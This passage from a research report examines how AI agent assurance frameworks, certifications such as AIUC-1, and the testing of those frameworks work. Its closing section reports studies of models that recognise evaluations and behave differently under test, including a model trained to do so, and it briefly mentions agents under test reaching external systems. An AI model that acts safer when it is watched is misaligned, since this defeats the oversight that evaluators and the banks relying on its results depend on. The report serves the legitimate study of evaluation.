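A separate comparability flag shows that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. Two banks' results can then be compared because their agents were tested with the same data and tools. The flag does not raise the headline level, because the shared environment differs from the banks' real systems. A Level 1 Profile with the flag could show that an agent did well on the benchmark without providing reliable information about the permissions the bank had given it.

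Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be cheap, Level 3 to cost more and benchmarking to cost the most. They hope benchmarks will eventually help banks that cannot afford to evaluate agents themselves. Those banks would still have to check their own settings.

### Who checks the agent, and who pays?

Hsu and colleagues have not settled who may act as an independent assessor for Level 3. The open issues include qualifications, rules on conflicts of interest, and whether assessors work on the bank's premises or receive the evidence elsewhere. They do not propose a rule on who pays.

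The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC compares it to SOC 2, a widely used security attestation that helps startups win business customers. The company also hopes to sell a lot of insurance. It predicted that the market for agent liability insurance would reach $500 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. The tests appear substantial. Sensiba, one of the scheme's provisionally accredited auditors, reports that an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

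The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes most of the roles below. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the scheme's first authorised auditor, adds the work on gaps:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the requirements | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent to certify and the auditor | The vendor |
| Find gaps and help the vendor to close them | AIUC |
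| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Review the evidence and write the audit report | The auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell insurance that the certificate makes available | AIUC |

AIUC helps to fix the agent and then tests whether the fixes worked, so its testing is not independent, even if an independent auditor uses the results. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that gives no advice and has no conflicts of interest, which may be a fair description of its own work.

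Vendors pay the auditors who assess them. Zeltser points out that auditors compete for repeat business, and compares the scheme to credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors now have more auditors to choose from, since Coalfire (2026) announced its own provisional accreditation in May. Competition may lower the price of an audit, but vendors can also use it to find a less demanding auditor.

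AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to fail dangerous agents, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. This argument is much weaker if AIUC earns fees and commissions while other insurers pay the claims. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman manager, mentions cover through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers take on risks. A buyer should therefore ask how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself. Insurance also does little to discourage harms that never lead to a claim, such as the unfair rejection of a job applicant who doesn't know that an agent treated her unfairly.

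LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers of the most advanced AI models select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. AIUC-1 combines insurance with certification by organisations that the certified company selects and pays.

**Are the tests and results public?** The kinds of test AIUC-1 uses are public, and they include attempts to make an agent leak data or call a tool unsafely. Schellman's account gives no test cases or pass marks. The results of individual certifications are harder to find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows that Alpharun, which sells AI sales coaching, has an AIUC-1 certificate, and gives the version of the standard and a date in July 2025. It does not include test results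 or identify the model version or tools audited.

AIUC may publish more detailed results than this one registry entry shows. The description of the Zeno.FM interview mentions a 100-page audit report, and Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the vendor's report covers. But a buyer who has to ask the vendor for the report cannot easily compare it with reports on competing agents, or find out how many agents failed. Zeltser also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

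AIUC has good reason to keep the exact prompts secret, because vendors could otherwise prepare their agents for them. But it could publish the scope, the number of runs, the pass marks and the number of failures without revealing the prompts.

Other schemes check the assessors themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) is a standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* programme assesses firms that test generative AI applications. Accreditation can exclude incompetent testers, but it does not by itself stop testers from wanting to please paying clients.

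For the Profile, banks could pay into a common fund, and a registry could assign each bank an assessor from a qualified list. The banks would still pay for the assessments, but an assessor who failed an agent would not lose the next job for doing so.

### How long does a result hold?

A certificate from last July may not describe the agent as it is today. AIUC-1 has an annual audit, with technical tests every quarter in between. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The Alpharun entry shows neither an expiry date nor the date of the latest quarterly test, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the certificate is current.

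The Profile ends on a fixed date or when an important change occurs, whichever comes first. In both of Hsu and colleagues' examples, the period is one month. Each Profile also has a machine-readable list that sorts changes by their effect:

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| The Profile becomes void | The bank removes a critical control, lets agents delegate in a new way, or changes the model in a way that can alter tested behaviour |
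| Somebody must repeat some of the tests | Invented example: the bank replaces one read-only database with another |
| None | Invented example: the bank changes the agent's display name |

An expiry date limits how long a claim stays in force after a change that nobody notices. If such a change is equally likely on any day and the next full test would reveal it, a claim that lasts 30 days stays in force for an average of 15 days after the change. With tests every 90 days, the average is 45. The shorter period requires more renewals, and a bank with 400 agents would have to renew 4,800 Profiles a year.

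In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option in which a Profile could lapse automatically after a set number of days unless somebody reasserts or revalidates it using fresh information. If everybody was too busy to do so, the claim would expire instead of staying in force. However, a new signature alone would not reveal that the model had changed.

### Checks between evaluations

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes regular checks between full evaluations and focuses on agents built by staff with no engineering training. It describes a large aerospace company where an agent in the legal department had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

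Under their proposal, the company first lists everything the agent depends on, including its model, tools, documents and permissions. It then writes a "readiness contract", the minimum conditions under which it considers the agent fit for use. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract has five:

1. The agent can reach its source documents and their index.
2. Sample queries return current and relevant material.
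3. The tools run and return the expected fields.
4. The agent's output has the required structure and contains every mandatory field.
5. The agent has a valid owner, and staff know where to send problems.

Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a model update. If a condition fails, the company should not treat the agent as fully ready, though some of its answers may still be correct. For a minor agent, the software may only notify the owner. If people rely on the agent regularly, the software should alert an administrator and may restrict the agent until somebody fixes the problem.

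A check can result in a pass, a fail, "unknown" or "not externally verifiable". Evaluators use "unknown" when nobody can establish how recent a document is, and "not externally verifiable" when the vendor does not let outsiders inspect a setting. The last two results are valuable because an evaluator who has to choose between pass and fail may be tempted to pass whatever she cannot see.

Levy and Berger tried a prototype on six scenarios they wrote themselves, and it reached the expected verdict in all six. They present this as an early sign that the idea is feasible, and did not measure how many faults the prototype would miss. The prototype is a chatbot built on a language model, so an update to that model could make the prototype unreliable too. They suggest giving the prototype its own fixed set of test cases.

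The five conditions show whether an agent still works, but not whether it stays within its authority. Even Levy and Berger's broader list of checks covers only whether the permissions an agent needs are still active, not whether it has gained any it shouldn't have. The money-laundering alert agent could pass every check on the day an administrator mistakenly gave it permission to file reports with the regulator. A bank should therefore also schedule checks of whether some forbidden actions would go through, and treat the agent as not ready if any would.

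### A vendor updates the model

Suppose a bank issues a Level 2 Profile for the alert agent on 1 March, valid for one month. On 12 March, the vendor moves the agent to a new version of its model and tells the bank.

The update is on the Profile's list, so the bank suspends the Profile, but this doesn't stop the agent. Hsu and colleagues give three options for a deployment with no available reliability claim: fix the problem, suspend the agent's work, or have somebody document that they accept a high risk. The bank goes back to the old version, which the vendor still supports for another month, and tests the new one separately. Before reinstating the Profile, it confirms that the old version and all the settings are exactly the ones it tested.

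The bank does not need to repeat every test with the same effort. The model cannot change which records the agent's login can open, so a quick check of the permissions is enough. But the model does affect what the agent attempts, whether it invents facts and whether it notices that a case is outside its domain. The bank repeats those tests in full, with these invented results:

| Test | Old version | New version | Floor |
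|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that senior analysts agree with | 90% | 97% | None |
| Out-of-domain cases that the agent recognises | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| Attempts at prohibited actions in 600 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narratives with invented facts in 600 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two percentages rises from 93.5% to 94%, and the new version is clearly better at ordinary cases. But it still fails a floor, so the bank cannot issue a Profile for it. Adding a filter that sends the agent only the right types of alert would help with alerts that are outside the domain from the start, but not with an ordinary alert that turns out to involve shell companies halfway through. The bank would have to test the agent again with the filter.

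Analysts also need to be retested. If the new version writes more convincing narratives, analysts may check them less carefully, and the old approval logs would not show this.

If the old Profile had been at Level 3, the bank's own tests would not be enough to keep that level. Once the new version met every floor, the bank could issue a Level 2 Profile, then return to Level 3 after an outside assessor had repeated the tests. Until then, an AIUC-1 certificate for the vendor's product would be of limited help unless the vendor could show that the latest quarterly tests used the new version.

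If the vendor changes the model without notice, the Profile stays in force until the end of March unless a scheduled check reveals the change. Suppose the bank gives the agent 20 fresh out-of-domain cases every day. The agent would miss about one every two days at the old rate and about two a day at the new rate, so one bad day would prove little. Over ten days, the bank would expect about 18 misses instead of 6, which would be hard to put down to chance. By then the agent might have mishandled real cases for ten days, so the bank would also need to have analysts review the alerts the agent had processed since the change.

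## Have the frameworks been tested, and why is testing them hard?

The bank's retest of its alert agent showed that the new version of the model missed too many cases outside its domain, but not whether the Profile itself was any good. An agent can meet every requirement of a framework and still do serious harm if the requirements don't cover the failure that causes it.

Testing a framework means finding out whether its requirements are worth meeting, which is a separate question from whether a particular agent meets them. Their value depends on whether different evaluators reach the same verdict, whether they find real faults, and whether agents that pass later cause fewer incidents. The papers that propose these frameworks cover testing agents in much more detail than testing the frameworks themselves.

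### What evidence the authors offer

| Framework | Evidence offered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1 (Sure) | Three illustrative cases, one of them with scores | Whether evaluators would find the same faults in real agents |
| The layers and placement test of Koch and Wellbrock | A synthesis of 24 sources and a worked example | Whether different people would place a requirement the same way |
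| The Profile (Hsu and colleagues) | Two illustrative claims and a plan for a pilot | What a Profile costs and whether it improves decisions |
| AGENTSAFE (Khan and colleagues) | A validation plan | Every result |
| AAGATE (Huang and colleagues) | Published code and screenshots | How many harmful actions it stops and how many valid ones it blocks |
| Continuous assurance (Levy and Berger) | A prototype tried on six scenarios | How many faults it misses and how often it raises false alarms |
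| The Three-Pillar framework (Cheng and colleagues) | A design | Whether it works in production |
| Singapore's framework | Companies' feedback and case studies | Whether those companies would have done worse without it |

Sure describes CAGE-1's cases as "illustrative scenarios, not claims about a specific customer deployment". In the table of scores for the $75,000 payment, the column headed "Observed difference" describes how the controls should behave, though readers could mistake its entries for experimental results. Sure doesn't identify an agent, give a number of runs or mention independent raters for those entries.

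Even with real data, this comparison of the same agent with and without controls would show only whether the controls help. CAGE-1 is a method for evaluating agents, so testing it means comparing evaluators who use it with evaluators who don't.

Sure proposes validating CAGE-1 by applying it to three to five agents, from one that answers HR questions to one that advises executives. The evaluator would introduce faults such as stale documents, poisoned memory and missing approvals, then check how the system responds and whether the records are complete. This is a reasonable start, but Sure does not specify what result would count against CAGE-1. The plan includes adjusting the scoring thresholds, so a poor result might lead to new thresholds rather than doubts about the framework.

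Khan and colleagues also plan tests that will measure, for example, how many hidden malicious instructions the guardrails block and how often the agent acts on facts it has made up. These figures would all describe the agent, so a hospital could get excellent results and still not know whether AGENTSAFE had helped its team choose the right scenarios. Khan and colleagues leave long-term studies of large deployments to future work.

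AAGATE is at least software that other people can run. Huang and colleagues report no measurements, yet they conclude that companies can be sure that "every heartbeat, side-effect, and policy decision is logged, validated, and reversible". Their screenshots cannot support that claim, and reversibility is hard to believe because nobody can reverse an email the recipient has already read. Since the code is public, an outsider could test the gateway by sending it a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests and counting how many of each it blocks.

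Levy and Berger come closest to a real test. They wrote down the expected finding for each of their six scenarios before they ran the prototype, and they published the instructions, scenarios and redacted results so that others can repeat the exercise. But four of the scenarios contain a definite fault, and the other two contain something that nobody can verify. None describes a healthy agent, so a prototype that never declared an agent ready could still have done well. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real problems, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate of only 61%. Levy and Berger leave a comparison with independently reported failures to later work.

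Koch and Wellbrock searched for literature on 17 April 2026 and kept fifteen research papers and nine official documents, which they coded by hand. They present their work as a bounded synthesis and report no new experiments, though some of their sources contain measurements. In Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark, none of the 16 agents tested had a safety score above 60%. The ToolSafe paper reports that checking each step cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average. These results suggest that agents need controls and that some controls help, but they don't test the framework that Koch and Wellbrock built from their sources.

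Koch and Wellbrock make four predictions that later studies could refute. One is that organisations that keep the full evidence bundle for risky actions will spend less on resolving disputes, and be able to replay more decisions, than organisations that log only final outputs. Only the claim about spending is a real prediction. Organisations that keep the bundle can replay more decisions almost by definition, because the bundle links to the full trace, which a log of final outputs lacks.

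*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, 2026), an earlier account of the Three-Pillar framework, lists three continuing projects: a Stanford laboratory's public deliberation about agents, an industry consortium, and open software tools. These may show what people want from agents and make the framework easier to adopt, but they would not show whether an organisation that follows it has fewer incidents.

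### The Profile's pilot programme

Hsu and colleagues have the most detailed plan for testing a framework. It has five phases:

| Phase | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the vocabulary | Two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words |
| 2. Compile Level 1 Profiles of real deployments | Businesses and risk committees use them, and they are affordable to produce |
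| 3. Test the same institutions' agents to produce Level 2 Profiles | The findings surprise the institutions, for example by revealing documented controls that nobody configured |
| 4. Settle the rules for independent assessors | Agreed rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and handling of evidence |
| 5. Build a shared test environment for one domain | The first results that people can compare across institutions |

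The plan's best feature is its conditions for stopping, which few proposals for a new standard specify. The programme would end in its second phase if Profiles turned out to be expensive, with few savings at scale, or if they did not help anyone make decisions.

The third phase has a weaker criterion, because it is judged by whether the tests surprise the bank. If a bank has configured everything correctly, good tests will find nothing surprising, and the phase will look like a failure. A false alarm would surprise the bank and make the phase look like a success. Planting known faults in some of the deployments would solve both problems, because the researchers would know what the tests should find.

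The five phases also do not compare the Profile with anything simpler. Hsu and colleagues say the Profile will need predictive value to become a standard, but they include the question of whether it predicts incidents only in a separate list of research questions.

### Would two evaluators agree?

The easiest useful study would give several evaluators the same evidence about the same agents and compare their verdicts. Hsu and colleagues plan to do this for autonomy tiers and action classes, and Koch and Wellbrock recommend it for their placement test. It would also suit CAGE-1, because evaluators could easily disagree about whether a control is "defined" or "enforced".

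Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two evaluators sort 100 deployments into tiers T2 and T3. Each puts 80 in T2, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If both had assigned the tiers at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

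Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The evaluators have achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which would be worrying if the tier determined which tests a bank had to run.

The evaluators should work from the raw settings and logs. If they all read the same well-written summary, they may agree only because its writer has already made the difficult judgements. They can also agree and be wrong, for instance if they all trust a setting that requires approval and none of them checks how quickly people approve.

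### Does a framework find more faults than a checklist?

Researchers can test whether evaluators are right by planting faults for them to find. One team prepares test copies of several agents and plants faults in some of them, such as a login with too much access, a disabled log or an approver who has left the company. Another team evaluates all the copies without knowing which have faults. The researchers then count the faults found and the false alarms. The same idea appeared earlier as a test of human reviewers, but here the planted errors are in the deployment.

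In Sure's plan, the evaluator who records the injected faults also judges the system's response. Separate teams would be better, because people find a fault more easily if they know it is there. Someone other than the framework's author should also choose the faults, preferably from real incidents. If all the faults came from CAGE-1's twelve dimensions, the study could not reveal anything the dimensions miss.

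A careful evaluator would find some faults with any framework, so the study needs a comparison. Half of the teams could use the full framework, while the others used a single page with five questions:

1. Who owns the agent?
2. What do its credentials allow?
3. What happens when it tries something forbidden?
4. Where is the record?
5. How do you stop it?

Both groups would need the same amount of time, because otherwise the extra hours might explain the extra faults. A second version could let each group work until it finished and record how long it took. If the group using the full framework found 18 of 24 faults in ten days and the group using the page of questions found 15 in two days, a company with 400 agents might use the page for most of them and keep the framework for agents that can move money.

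Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose one method finds 60% of faults and the other finds 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 attempts per method, each aimed at finding one fault, assuming the attempts are independent. Several teams could examine the same faults, but their results would be less independent, so researchers would need more attempts.

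### Do good results predict fewer incidents?

The most important study would also be the slowest, because researchers would have to score many agents, wait a year, and then check whether the agents with better scores had caused fewer incidents. It would test what an owner wants to know when she signs off on an agent.

Serious incidents are uncommon, so the study would need many agents. If 1% of high-scoring agents and 3% of low-scoring agents had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 770 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so several would have to share data. Researchers could also count near misses, such as forbidden payments that the software blocked. Near misses are more common, but they predict serious incidents only if both have the same causes.

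The results could still mislead, because companies give their strongest controls to their most dangerous agents. A payment agent with excellent scores might cause more incidents than a badly controlled agent that summarises help pages. Companies may also restrict agents that score badly, which prevents some of the incidents the scores predicted. Researchers should therefore compare agents with similar permissions and record what each company did after it saw the scores.

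All these studies rely on tests of individual agents at some point, and those tests have problems of their own.

### Behaviour that varies from run to run

An agent may handle the same request differently each time, so a single run shows only what it can do. Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs, and more of them where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences.

Running each task repeatedly reveals differences between agents that an average would hide. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time on a set of ten tasks. The first always succeeds on nine tasks and fails on the tenth, while the second fails one time in ten on every task. If testers run each task once, both agents will probably get about nine out of ten. Twenty runs of each task would show that the first agent's owner can fix the problem by no longer giving it the tenth task, but the second agent's owner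 needs to check its work on every task. The second agent has only a 43% chance of completing eight tasks in a row without an error.

Hsu and colleagues want each evaluation to record its random settings, which helps others reproduce a failure. But testers should vary these settings between runs, because a hundred runs with the same settings might contain little more information than one.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

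If an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

P(no failure) = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will therefore pass a test of 100 runs about 90% of the time. The table shows how quickly the problem grows:

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
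|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | About 30,000 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%, which gives n ≈ 3/p. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Even 3,000 runs without a failure may not be enough. If the shop's refund agent handles 10,000 returns a month, a failure rate just below 0.1% means almost ten bad refunds a month. The shop can probably tolerate that, but a bank could not accept ten unauthorised transfers. A change of model can also invalidate the result, so testers may have to repeat the work several times a year.

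The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which they may not be. Testers might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. Suppose the agent always fails in one situation that arises in 1% of real cases. Thirty scenarios chosen at random from real work have a 74% chance of missing that situation, and repeating them does not lower that chance. If they miss it, the test would produce 3,000 clean runs for an agent that fails ten times as often as the testers believe possible.

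Testers can find failures in fewer runs by concentrating on hard cases. Suppose 2% of returns involve a customer who pressures the agent to break the rules, and the agent gives in to 5% of these customers but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who sampled returns at random would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but one who tested only the difficult customers would need 59. The tester has to know which cases are hard, and must also know how common they are to work out the overall failure rate.

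A company can guard against the worst outcomes by putting a limit in the payment software and testing that limit directly. It should not depend on measuring the tiny probability of those outcomes. It can then use the remaining test runs to check behaviour that no rule covers, such as inventing facts.

### Test settings unlike production

Testers usually work with tidy data and systems that respond promptly, but a live payment system might take a minute to confirm a payment. An agent that has never encountered such a delay could treat the payment as failed and send it again.

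Hsu and colleagues call the gap between test and production a persistent weakness of every benchmark. Under the Profile, every result must therefore come with a statement of how closely the test matched the real deployment. The statement covers the tools, data, permissions, response times, kinds of failure and people affected, along with any known differences.

From that statement, a reader learns that the test system was faster than the live one, but not whether the difference matters. To find out, a bank could use shadow mode, one of the controls that Hsu and colleagues list. The agent receives real cases and decides what to do, but the software does not carry out its decisions. If the agent escalates 97% of out-of-domain alerts in the test environment and only 88% in shadow mode, the bank knows that its test results are too optimistic.

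Shadow mode also can't show whether the agent would pay twice when a confirmation is slow, because no payments go out. The company could look for this kind of mistake by deliberately slowing down the test system, then letting the agent pay a few vendors with a low payment cap.

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous, because an agent needs working tools and connections to behave as it would in production. Agents under evaluation reached external systems in 2026, so the test environment needs controls too. Hsu and colleagues cite a news report of one such case as evidence that teams may not know what their own agents can reach.

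### Tools that nobody can list

A test of prohibited actions works best if the testers know every tool the agent can use. Hsu and colleagues point out that published designs for running agents safely assume that a list of these tools exists, that every tool call passes through a control, and that the agent cannot gain new tools while running. A bank with decades of old software may not be able to produce the list. An agent that can write and run its own programs makes the problem worse, because each program is in effect a new tool.

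Exhaustive testing would be impossible even with a complete list. A platform with a thousand tools, such as Stripe's, allows almost a billion sequences of three different tools, and some dangerous actions need more than three steps.

Testers can start by listing the systems they want to protect. A bank may not know every script that could start a payment, but it does know its payment systems, customer databases and mail gateways. It can restrict what the agent's account may do in each of these, then have testers try to get past the restrictions by any route they can find. Each system should refuse requests by default, so that a tool nobody knew about has no authority to make payments.

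This approach works only if each destination can tell agents apart from other users and limit what they do. Some old systems accept any request from inside the company's network. In that case, the bank could keep the agent off the network or put a gateway in front of the old system.

Hsu and colleagues say that a deployment whose tools nobody can list deserves close scrutiny, whatever its claimed tier. They ask readers whether the Profile should accommodate such deployments or record the missing list as a gap. Their label U, for deployments with unspecified limits, would fit an agent with unknown tools unless controls at the destinations establish what it can do.

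### Errors in the scoring

A test can be realistic and long enough but still give the wrong answer if its scoring is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that many agent benchmarks set up tasks or reward results badly. SWE-bench Verified, which has agents fix bugs in real software, used too few test cases, so an incorrect fix could pass. τ-bench, which simulates customers talking to agents that use tools, counted empty responses as successes.

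According to the paper, these errors can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse than it is, in relative terms. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time could appear to succeed 60% of the time. The paper proposes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines based on its authors' experience, a survey of good practice, and problems that others had reported. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with an especially complex design, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

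If testers check a control by submitting only forbidden payments, an agent that has crashed will pass every time because it makes no payments. This repeats the mistake with empty responses.

Scoring errors distort results especially when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 10,000 runs. An automatic scorer that catches 9 of these failures but wrongly flags 1% of the good runs, or about 100, would report roughly 109 failures, more than ten times the true number. Now suppose the scorer raises no false alarms but misses half of all failures. If it flagged none in 3,000 runs, we could say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.2%, whereas a perfect scorer would put it below 0.1%.

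Testers can check a scorer by giving it runs whose correct result they already know. These should include runs by an agent that does nothing, an agent that breaks the rules on purpose, and a person who does the job properly. Testers should also read a sample of ordinary runs, including some that passed. Hsu and colleagues add that testers should protect the correct answers, try to manipulate the scorer themselves, and investigate unusual successes. These checks take time, but without them a company may spend weeks improving an agent that was fine, or approve one that learned to score well without doing the job properly.

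### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may not apply to ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, explains that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

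Models sometimes remark on being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), agents with assigned personalities answered a series of questions. The sceptical agent complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. This suggests that whether an agent recognises a test depends partly on its instructions as well as its model, so testers should measure recognition for each configuration. The evidence is only suggestive because each agent answered every question once, in a single long conversation, and its suspicions grew as the questions continued.

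*SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of AI models both in single exchanges and in continuous control of a simulated robot. Among hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the single exchanges and 6% of the robot-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. Two other models with public weights also acted unsafely less often when they seemed suspicious.

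As a rough calculation, suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 19% of tests, and acts unsafely 24% of the time when it does and 39% when it doesn't. If it never has this suspicion in real use, testing would give an unsafe rate of 36%, compared with 39% in real use. If the model recognised every test, the test result would be 24%.

This assumes that the suspicion caused the safer behaviour, but an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the test required it to pour the liquid and did so.

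Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence of whether that awareness affects behaviour, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found little or no effect on their answers.

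A test may therefore still be useful even if a model might recognise it, but evaluators can't assume that recognition is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of visible suspicion is weak evidence that the model was unaware. In *SayDo*, the GPT models also returned their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions. The paper on disposition drift describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually can't do this, because it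 has no access to the model's internals.

The hidden scenarios in the Profile's shared test environment would keep a vendor from training an agent on the answers, but the agent could still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions.

A bank can check from the outside whether its alert agent behaves differently when tested. It could give the agent some out-of-domain cases in a scheduled test and slip similar ones into its normal queue, with software that stops any decision on them from taking effect. If the agent misses 3% of the cases in the scheduled test and 9% of those in the queue, the bank should use the 9% figure until it can explain the difference. The agent might have recognized the test, or real work might be messier than the test.

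Whether the agent recognises a test matters much less for limits that software enforces. A payment system that refuses any transfer above $50,000 without approval will do so whether or not the agent thinks somebody is watching. The bank still has to rely on the agent's own behaviour when the agent writes a narrative or decides which alerts to escalate, so hidden test cases are most worth the effort for those tasks.
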